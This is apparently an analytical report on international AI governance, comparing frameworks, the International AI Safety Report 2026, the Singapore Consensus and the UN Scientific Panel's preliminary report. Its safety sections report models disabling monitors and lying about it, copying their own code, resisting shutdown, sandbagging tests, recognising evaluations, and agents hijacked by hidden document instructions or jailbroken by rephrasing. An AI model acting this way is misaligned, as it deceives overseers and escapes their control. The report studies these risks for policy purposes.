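Ministers had committed to this work six months earlier in ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), adopted in Hanoi on 15 January. They promised to map the Hiroshima code to ASEAN's guide on generative AI, published a year before. That guide expands an earlier one, ASEAN (2024), in which the organisation deploying a system assesses the system's risk and then decides how closely humans should supervise it. Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, reported that ASEAN's members follow the expanded guide voluntarily.

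Iida gave no figures and named no gap, so it is hard to judge how much his finding means. Culture might well explain a difference over acceptable content, but it would be a poor explanation for a difference over whether outsiders test a model. Some gaps may come from a difference in scope, since the Hiroshima code is for developers of the most advanced systems, while the ASEAN guides also cover organisations that only use AI. Both frameworks are voluntary, so no government had to change anything for them to match.

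### Why automated mapping failed

There are dozens of frameworks and hundreds of possible pairs, so Infosys, an Indian IT company that has to comply with rules in many countries, tried using a language model to compare them. Its representative, Syed Ahmed, told the session that his team had expected this to be easy but had failed.

Ahmed gave "transparency" as an example. In ISO standards, he said, it means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU AI Act it means that a company must supply sufficient evidence, including system logs. An AI model asked to map the texts will match the two because their broad intent is the same, but a company could explain its model well and still have no logs. Ahmed concluded that the mapping has to go two or three levels down, to individual controls, and that countries should jointly build a detailed map of those controls before automating anything.

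Other readers would dispute his definitions, which supports his case. Dhiman lists record-keeping and transparency as separate duties under the AI Act, and notes that the Act has another set of transparency duties for lower-risk systems. Butt and colleagues do match the ISO and EU provisions on transparency, under a control about telling people what a system can and cannot do.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a study at Japan's AI Safety Institute, used five language models to compare a British research agenda with nine other policy documents under 15 headings, scoring each similarity from 0 to 5. The scores depended heavily on the model. Three human experts also scored two of the nine pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, on a scale where two points separate "partial overlap"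 from "nearly identical".

The human scores are also imperfect. The experts worked from summaries written by models, and under the security heading they gave scores of 0, 2 and 3. The scale is a bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps, because a pair of documents scores zero both when one has nothing under a heading and when the two say mostly different things. All five models were well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models might come closer to the experts' scores, but finding gaps would still require a better scale.

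Semitsu and colleagues recommend using models to draft comparisons for people to review. *AspisAI* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a language model only proposes matches and fixed rules accept or reject them. This should stop some bad matches, but the rules cannot add a match that the model missed. The developers demonstrated the wider system on a fictional energy company with gaps planted in its records, which is much easier than comparing six international texts full of vague terms such as "appropriate".

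### A worked example: independent testing before release

Bogantes and Finlay's article contains one item precise enough to assess, a call for developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The source texts are weaker on this point. Under the Hiroshima code, testing should involve independent outsiders as well as the developer's own staff, but the code sets no pass mark. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". An organisation can follow the NIST framework with internal experts who did not build the system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so it does not show that anyone independent has tested a particular model.

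The table below illustrates how a gap assessment for this item might look. It uses invented figures for ten hypothetical developers, each of which released one frontier model in the past year.

| Requirement | Indicator | Present state (invented) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone independent tests the model before release | A report by an outside tester, dated before the release | 6 of 10 developers | Practice gap: four models had no outside test |
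| The tester uses agreed thresholds | The report compares each result with a threshold that governments have endorsed | 0 of 10; all six reports use the developer's own thresholds | Practice gap that governments must close, by agreeing thresholds |
| The developer holds back a model that fails | A published release decision that cites the test results | 2 of 10 developers | Practice gap: outsiders cannot check the other eight decisions |
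| The tests predict harm in use (an assumption behind the item) | Models with better results have fewer serious incidents later | No study | Evidence gap: more testing alone would not close it |

The score in the first row depends on how the baseline defines "independent", even though that row looks the most solid. If developers paid the testers in four of the six cases, a baseline that excludes testers paid by developers would lower the score from six to two. A Dialogue that changed this definition from one year to the next could report progress or decline that had not happened.

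The real world most resembles the invented one in the second row. Notes from a February 2026 meeting, *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), list the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a common testing framework with shared risk categories, which the UN Panel would develop with regulators. The Seoul commitments let companies set the thresholds, whereas a UN Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, told the Geneva session that governments should set them and block any system that exceeds them. A baseline item is much weaker if developers can set their own thresholds for it.

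### How much has to be the same

Bogantes wants to start with less than a full baseline. Under her plan for Costa Rica, "minimal viable interoperability", countries would advance five things before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of evaluating models in many languages. They would keep their own laws and move at a pace that suits their institutions. Later they might recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates.

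Any minimum could end up at the level of the least willing participant. The Emirati adviser warned of a "lowest common denominator", but she was talking about a single standard for everybody. She preferred compatibility in the few components that matter most to most countries, which is close to what Costa Rica prefers.

The worry applies more to mutual recognition in Bogantes's plan than to a shared vocabulary or a common incident form, which have no level of strictness to lower. If every country must accept every other country's test results, a developer can go to the most lenient tester, and that tester in effect sets the standard for every country.

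The UN would face the same problem in turning a crosswalk into a baseline. If it keeps only what all the source texts share, the item on independent testing would be reduced to something like "assess risks". If it takes the strictest version, as Butt and colleagues usually did, the baseline would include a rule that many governments and companies have never accepted. Bogantes and Finlay do not make clear which method they have in mind, and the choice probably matters more than the list of sources.

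Even Leonardo Cervera Navas, who held up aviation as the model, asked only for a minimum that every country would apply: "some basic safety and ethical rules". In New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, brought out a weakness in the aviation comparison. According to Digital Watch, she explained that authorities set safe distances between aircraft only after extensive research, testing and simulation. AI has far less of this evidence, and a uniform rule based on a bad test would spread the same mistake to every country.

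For several developing countries, the main concern is who writes the rules. Pakistan's delegate wanted common standards to come from open, collaborative bodies. He added that even with a common vocabulary, countries without the capacity to test AI would have to take other people's assurances on trust. Proposals already differ on who should take part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes G7 commitments in 2026, mainly on child safety, including a move towards a harmonised framework "among advanced economies". The World Internet Conference report, written by an expert group co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for a framework centred on the UN.

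### Agreement on paper and what people do

Even a perfect crosswalk compares only documents, not what organisations do. Butt and colleagues state that their results do not establish that any organisation is ready to comply, and NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean either text fully covers the other. In the Japanese study, all three experts gave the 2023 US executive order on AI 4 out of 5 for similarity to the British agenda on sharing information responsibly. The US government had rescinded the order in January 2025, over a year before the study appeared, so the document they scored was no longer US policy by then.

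Texts that remain in force may have little effect either. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi panel that standards have no impact without an agency able to enforce them. Similarly, companies may not keep the Seoul commitments or report fully under the Hiroshima process.

Voluntary frameworks sometimes gain legal weight. Colorado's original AI law allowed companies to cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence, which gave them a reason to follow voluntary texts until the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Identifying missing requirements is also useful. Latvia's delegate pointed out that there is no shared standard for documenting the origin of training data. Some developers may document it carefully anyway, but without a common standard a regulator has little basis for comparing them.

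Weather forecasters have a better way of checking their standards. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the session that countries have exchanged weather data for more than 150 years, and that people trust forecasts because someone compares them with the weather that follows. The equivalent test for an AI baseline would be whether developers who meet it produce systems that cause less harm than those of developers who don't.

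## Scientific synthesis outside the United Nations

There is little research on whether developers with good safety practices cause less harm. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that current practices reduce risk and concluded that it is hard to tell because there is so little incident reporting and monitoring. Their report is a scientific synthesis, in which experts select published studies, weigh them against each other and state how sure they are of the result. They do not test any AI systems themselves.

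For example, the report reviewed several studies of AI's effect on jobs. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no link between AI and total employment. Other studies found that since late 2022 employment had fallen among young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in those occupations had held steady or risen. In Britain, exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff. These findings are compatible because a fall among early-career workers can be too small to show in a national total. The report therefore found no effect on overall employment so far but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. It also pointed out a flaw in most of this research, which relies on estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could do because data on actual use is scarce.

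Another team could have given the British study more weight or left it out. Readers can rarely check such choices, so it matters who makes them.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), and to an Expert Advisory Panel.

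Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of that panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept and have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

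As a result, no government can strike out a sentence it dislikes, and the writers can be much more specific than the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue. The drawback is that no government has agreed to the findings. Britain also has a larger role than the other sponsors. It owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat. The writers make no policy recommendations.

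### Findings of the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its findings describe AI as it was about a year ago. By then, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged".

The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and society-wide effects. Under malicious use, it reports that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Several developers had also added safeguards to new models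 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Malfunctions range from invented facts to a loss of human control over AI, which the writers thought the systems of the time could not cause. Effects on society include a possible loss of human skill. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

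Safeguards had improved, but people could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The suggested response is to layer several imperfect safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse, input and output filters, and user monitoring.

The most important finding for anyone building a baseline is probably what the writers call the "evaluation gap", the poor match between a model's test results and its behaviour in use. They cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks, which are standard tests, so a baseline that used benchmark scores as its indicator would not have detected the increase in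 errors.

Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous skills after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean that a model is harmless or that it detected the test and changed its behaviour.

### Gaps and disagreements in the report

The International AI Safety Report lists evidence gaps for each topic. Some are questions nobody can answer yet, such as how capable a model would have to be before it was likely to undermine human control, or how long-term use of AI companions affects people. Others exist only for outsiders, because developers publish only part of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released.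 Further research would help with the first kind of gap, but the second requires disclosure, which a committee of scientists can't compel.

A third kind of gap concerns companies' voluntary safety commitments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to say how far companies keep such commitments or what prevents them from doing so.

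The International AI Safety Report describes a serious disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it, and reviews the evidence on each point.

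There was some evidence that models could evade human oversight. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and later gave false accounts of what they had done. One model copied what researchers had told it was its own code to a new server. But models also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concluded that the systems of 2025 posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that there was too little evidence to say whether later systems would.

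They treat economists' disagreement over jobs similarly. Much of it is about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

This is more useful than the closing summaries in Geneva because a reader can see which future observations would support each side. But neither includes an estimate of how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't easily tell a small minority from an even split.

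### The evidence dilemma

The report also popularized the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem governments face because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts now may adopt useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Some governments decided which models needed extra precautions by setting a threshold for the amount of computing used to train them. Developers then found that they could improve a model by giving it more computing while it answers, which doesn't count towards the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective.

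Biological weapons show the danger of waiting for evidence, since the clearest proof that a model can help a novice build one would be an attack. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 did not know whether their models posed this danger. Unnecessary safeguards would probably have led to some refused questions from legitimate biologists, while leaving out necessary ones could have done far more harm. How much evidence to wait for therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as how likely the harm is.

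The dilemma is partly a product of secrecy, which governments can reduce. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce or call for measures such as safety disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which should make evidence available sooner. Companies have tried "if-then" commitments, in which they decide in advance which safeguards to add if a model reaches a given level of ability. This avoids a debate about safeguards when the model reaches that level, but it relies on tests that can detect the ability, which the evaluation gap makes uncertain.

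According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN Panel made the same point in July 2026, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so this may not be an independent view.

At the civil society meetings in Geneva on 8 July, participants in a session on red lines asked policymakers to act on the harms that human rights groups have already documented, without waiting for scientific consensus, Global Network Initiative reports. This is a strong argument for acting on fake sexual images of real people, because nobody disputes that these images exist. It helps much less with biological weapons or loss of control, where there are no victims yet to document.

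### Measuring change between editions

A yearly report could in principle show whether things are getting better or worse. Coding allows a fair comparison between the two editions. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This increase of at least threefold fits the research they cite, in which the length of task that agents can handle doubles roughly every seven months, a rate equivalent to growing 3.3 times in a year (2 to the power of 12/7).

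The comparison works because researchers used the same unit both times, how long a skilled person needs for the task. The summary of progress on safeguards has no such unit. It reports that attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than before but still at a relatively high rate, and that reliable testing before release has become harder. These findings give only the direction of change, so a reader can't combine them to determine whether AI was safer in 2026 than in 2025.

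According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies adopting risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, though the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain.

The second edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, so readers can't track those subjects between editions. Reporting the same few measures in each edition would help, such as the share of a standard set of attacks that gets past the leading models' safeguards. But developers would soon train their models against a set that never changed, so someone would have to update it without making it easier or harder, which is difficult.

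### The Singapore Consensus

The International AI Safety Report covers what is known and what is missing, while the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers what researchers should work on next. Singapore hosted the first meeting for the Consensus in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new text followed in July.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document in 2026. They included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. China is outside the institutes' network, but its companies and researchers helped to write the document.

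The text began as a synthesis of research proposals drawn from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The draft went to a 14-member steering committee and all conference participants, and was revised several times after they commented in writing and in person. The final version covers "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The published account mentions no vote. A topic's inclusion is good evidence that few participants strongly objected to it, but weaker evidence that most would rank it first.

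Agreement was also easier because the organisers limited the document to technical research and left out research on policy. The document emphasises "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. One example it gives is thresholds for unacceptable risk.

The 2025 version had three research areas:

- **Risk assessment:** how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm.
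- **Development:** how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result.
- **Control:** how to monitor a system in use and step in when it goes wrong.

The 2026 version adds societal resilience, which covers tracking AI across society, preparing for failures and misuse, and responding to them. It says this is needed because growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention is not enough. A new companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it.

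Sometimes the two documents take up the same problem, and the difference in purpose is then easy to see.

| Problem | Finding in the International AI Safety Report | Research priority in the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Models notice when someone is testing them | Testers could miss dangerous abilities before release | Remove the cues that give a test away, and make tests harder to game |
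| Anyone can download open-weight models and alter them | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers cannot recall a released model | Test how a model behaves after deliberate retraining for harm; find ways to delete dangerous knowledge so that retraining cannot restore it |
| People use AI to make sexual images without consent | The harm is well documented, but data on how common and severe it is remains limited | Measure how often it happens and how it affects children; standardise the tools for detecting such images |

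The first problem had already affected real tests by the time of the second meeting. The Consensus describes an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by the testing group Apollo Research. The model often wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

Some gaps in AI safety are largely gaps in practice rather than research. The Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On child sexual abuse images, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. These findings are more convincing because they came from a meeting of researchers, who had good reason to ask for more research.

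### A safety report from the global South

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI thinks that existing reports look for risk in the wrong place. It began at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 because the global South was underrepresented in AI safety governance, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Three months later it announced a Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) names Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate as co-chairs and says the first edition will appear before the Swiss summit in 2027. The network plans to study how people in the global South build, use and maintain AI, which harms are specific to their circumstances, and where existing safety frameworks fall short.

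The network presented the project in Geneva on 8 July. The Global Network Initiative refers in one place to "early findings", but its fuller account of the session describes a concept and an outline offered for comment. The group has therefore made an argument so far but has yet to produce the evidence for it.

The argument is that safety research concentrates on what the most advanced models can do and overlooks the conditions in which people use them. Failures are harder to detect where institutions have little capacity, and nobody may be held responsible for them. Many countries also depend on foreign companies for models, computing power and safety expertise. Users can get past a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little written material online.

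Bengio and colleagues partly support the last point, reporting that people can sometimes bypass safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in the training data. They also call for more research on how risks differ in Asia, Africa and Latin America. That call does not itself show how the risks differ, and a team that starts from those regions is more likely to know where to look.

### Criticisms and replies

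The group of authors is fairly small. Almost all the writers of the International AI Safety Report work for institutions in Europe or North America. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, who also helped to coordinate the writing in Singapore. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the lead writers there, had both worked on the report, Casper as a writer and Mindermann as scientific adviser to the chair. Bengio was on the Singapore steering committee. Even the global South project overlaps with the other efforts, since the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists Marivate as a panel member.

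Some overlap is inevitable in a young field. The reviewers, who included Digital Futures Lab, are a more varied group than the writers, but they can only advise. The Singapore text draws on the report and has some of the same authors, so where the two agree, the Singapore text adds less support than an independent team's work would have.

Critics, including Sam Gregory in Geneva, also object to the emphasis on severe risks. The 2026 edition increased that emphasis by narrowing its subject to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the evidence dilemma is most acute where the science is least developed, and that others, including the UN Panel, cover the wider effects of AI. The edition still covers some everyday harms, such as fraud, fake intimate images and dependence on AI companions. The division of labour is sensible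 as long as governments read both reports, because this one covers biological weapons at length but contains almost nothing about biased decisions on loans or benefits.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the report's evidence ages too fast, and its own leaders have raised it themselves. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single yearly report could not keep up with the field. They responded by publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025), and the second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

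Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for updates. The February report left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. By July, the Singapore Consensus reported that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. It also warned that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible within months or years.

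The team showed that it can work quickly when it published two updates in six weeks in 2025. But no update to the 2026 edition seems to have appeared by late October, when *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still cited the February text. Without an update, a minister who reads the latest edition in December 2026 will see evidence at least a year old.

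## Scientific synthesis at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared in September 2026. Before that, the Panel spent about three months on its *Preliminary Report*, which it released on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. The report's central warning, given on its web page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

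### Members and rules

António Guterres proposed the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. Inquirer Plus reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and that the American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. The public criteria covered expertise, an interdisciplinary outlook and a balance of regions and genders, but with about 65 applicants per place, they can't explain why one good candidate was chosen over another.

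The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men, most of them academics. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each employ one member. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before becoming director of a Chinese research laboratory. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and campaigns for press freedom and reliable public information.

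Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the post as unpaid, so members generally keep their jobs, and a few are employed by the industry they are helping to assess. Resolution 79/325 neither requires anyone to publish the interests that members disclose nor bars members from working on topics where they have a stake.

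The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule lets 40 people from very different fields finish a text in three months, because one member's objection need not hold up a sentence. It can also hide disagreement. If 38 members accepted a claim about AI and jobs, but the two who know most about labour markets rejected it, the claim could still go in, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from one that all 40 accepted. The report doesn't state how many members must agree, or what happens to the views of those who don't.

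UN staff support the Panel's work. Three editors from the UN's university helped with drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies. According to the United Nations FAQ on the Panel, the secretariat does not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

### Findings on the state of safety

The Panel covers seven domains: AI science; applications in health, education, farming and research; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Much of its report is about the benefits of AI, such as a programme in India that has screened more than 600,000 people for a form of diabetic eye disease.

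On safety, the Panel found no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers can also turn agents against their users by hiding instructions in documents that the agents read. This method got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Adding a human reviewer, at the end of a process or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The Panel also found that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, so a baseline that included it would have no indicator for it.

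AI models' hacking skills had improved very quickly. The best score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The developers of the Firefox browser, using Anthropic's Mythos model, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same skill, so the companies with such models restricted access to them.

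The United Nations report devotes far more space to everyday harms than the International AI Safety Report does. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has confused intravenous antibiotics with intravenous insecticides. Safeguards are also weaker in languages like Tigrinya, so a good safety score in English is weak evidence that the same model is safe in Tigrinya.

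### Six problems of measurement

The Panel thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure it, and gives six reasons.

AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and, apart from a few disclosures required by law, choose which results to share with government experts. The Panel concludes that without an equivalent of the standardised, independent assessment used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

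If a public test's questions and solutions are in a model's training data, the model can memorise the answers. It may then do well on that test and badly on similar questions it has not seen. Testers therefore increasingly keep their questions private.

Many tests have become too easy. Once all the leading models score close to 100%, a test can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

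The Panel defines deception by AI models as systematically misleading others about what a system knows, plans or can do, and reports that researchers see it more and more often in practice. The only source it cites there is a 2024 survey, which documents examples of deception but can't show a trend up to 2026.

Models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, as the International AI Safety Report also warned. The Panel notes that a person could instruct a model to do this, so a deliberately poor score does not necessarily originate with the model.

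Agents are harder to test than chatbots. They use tools and work on long tasks with nobody watching each step, and methods for judging how agents affect their surroundings are still immature. When several agents interact, they may interfere with each other, come into conflict or collude, and testing one agent alone can't reveal this. The Panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users.

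Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable, so an assessor who knows that both are possible can't simply adjust a score up or down. Underestimating a dangerous skill is the worse error, because it could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### Three responses

One response is to replace quizzes with tasks in a working environment. An evaluator might give a model a practice computer network to break into and record how far it gets. Models would find such a test hard to pass from memory, and the evaluator can make it more difficult as they improve. These environments cost much more to build than a set of questions, and few organisations have invested enough to do so.

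Interpretability researchers try to find out what is happening inside a model. The simplest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which helps only if that reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can also train a small program on a model's internal activity to detect, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators can't do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them much deeper access than usual.

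Finally, the Panel suggests continuing to measure systems after release, using incident reports, users' accounts of their experiences, and anonymous usage data. This should help with models that recognise tests, because the evidence comes from real use. However, there is no common standard for analysing usage data while protecting privacy, and nobody can monitor open models that people run on their own computers.

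The three responses would help considerably with the problems of memorised answers, easy tests and agents. They would help much less with developers' control of the evidence, because two of them rely on access or data that developers must provide. The Panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", which seems right for the technical problems, but access depends on law and commercial pressure.

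### Governance instruments and evidence gaps

The Panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary commitments and codes of ethics. It found them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely accompanied by any measure of their real-world effect. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. For instance, a company might count how many employees have taken an ethics course without checking whether its products then harm fewer people.

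The number 40 is a count of types, so all voluntary commitments by developers could count as one type, however many companies make them. The Panel says it has an inventory but doesn't include it in the report, so outsiders can't check what the Panel counted or repeat the count in 2027.

The Panel also calls the existing instruments insufficient. This is a stronger claim than saying that their effects are unknown, and it is hard to see how the same evidence could support both. If nobody has measured a law's effects, there is an evidence gap, and the law may be working well. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, raise a related objection in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They ask why the report dwells on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks instead of building on rules already in operation, such as the EU AI Act and China's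 binding rules on algorithms. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

They worry that the Panel's approach could encourage governments to intervene case by case. Their example is a June 2026 directive from the US Department of Commerce that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The directive came before the report, so it illustrates the danger but is not an effect of the Panel's work.

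The list of evidence gaps has seven entries, which the Panel offers as examples:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- AI's full environmental cost
- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture, politics and society

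Three of these gaps bear directly on safety: weapons, governance, and the effects on people and society. Surprisingly, the list omits loss of control, even though the Panel says elsewhere in the report that keeping agents controllable and stopping them from deceiving evaluators are unsolved problems. This seems to be a large evidence gap, and a delegate who read only the list would miss it.

### How quickly the scores aged

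The evidence chapter opens with benchmark scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. Both figures were out of date by the autumn. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a newer result for Humanity's Last Exam, and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives a newer one for FrontierMath.

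| Benchmark | UN preliminary report | Autumn 2026 | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45% | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Fable could use tools; the Panel took its figure from a public leaderboard and does not give the conditions |
| FrontierMath | 88% | 94% (best model by September) | The Panel's figure is for tiers 1 to 3, without the hardest problems; Todd's may not cover the same tiers |

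Some of the 29-point rise on Humanity's Last Exam may come from tools such as web search, which can help a model answer factual questions. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions. Because the questions differ, this result is better evidence that scores have risen than of how much they have risen.

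If the two figures cover the same problems, the share of FrontierMath that the best model fails has halved, from 12% to 6%. That leaves little room for improvement, so by the next annual report the benchmark may well be too easy to show any progress. This is one of the measurement problems the Panel described.

The length of programming tasks that agents can complete has no such ceiling. One chart in the United Nations report shows this length doubling every 4.6 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 4.5 times in the ten months between the preliminary report and the second Dialogue. Findings about institutions should stay accurate for longer, because facts such as who controls the test data don't change when scores rise.

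### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

Governments now have two international syntheses to read.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI, mainly general-purpose systems |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, with Bengio as chair | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
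| Final say over the text | The writers, with Bengio ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus |
| Outside review | Researchers, companies, civil society and nominees of 29 countries | None described; the Panel plans to consult outside experts on later work |
| Loss of control | No immediate risk from the systems of 2025; experts disagree about later ones | The risk grows as agents gain autonomy, and reliable methods of control are lacking |

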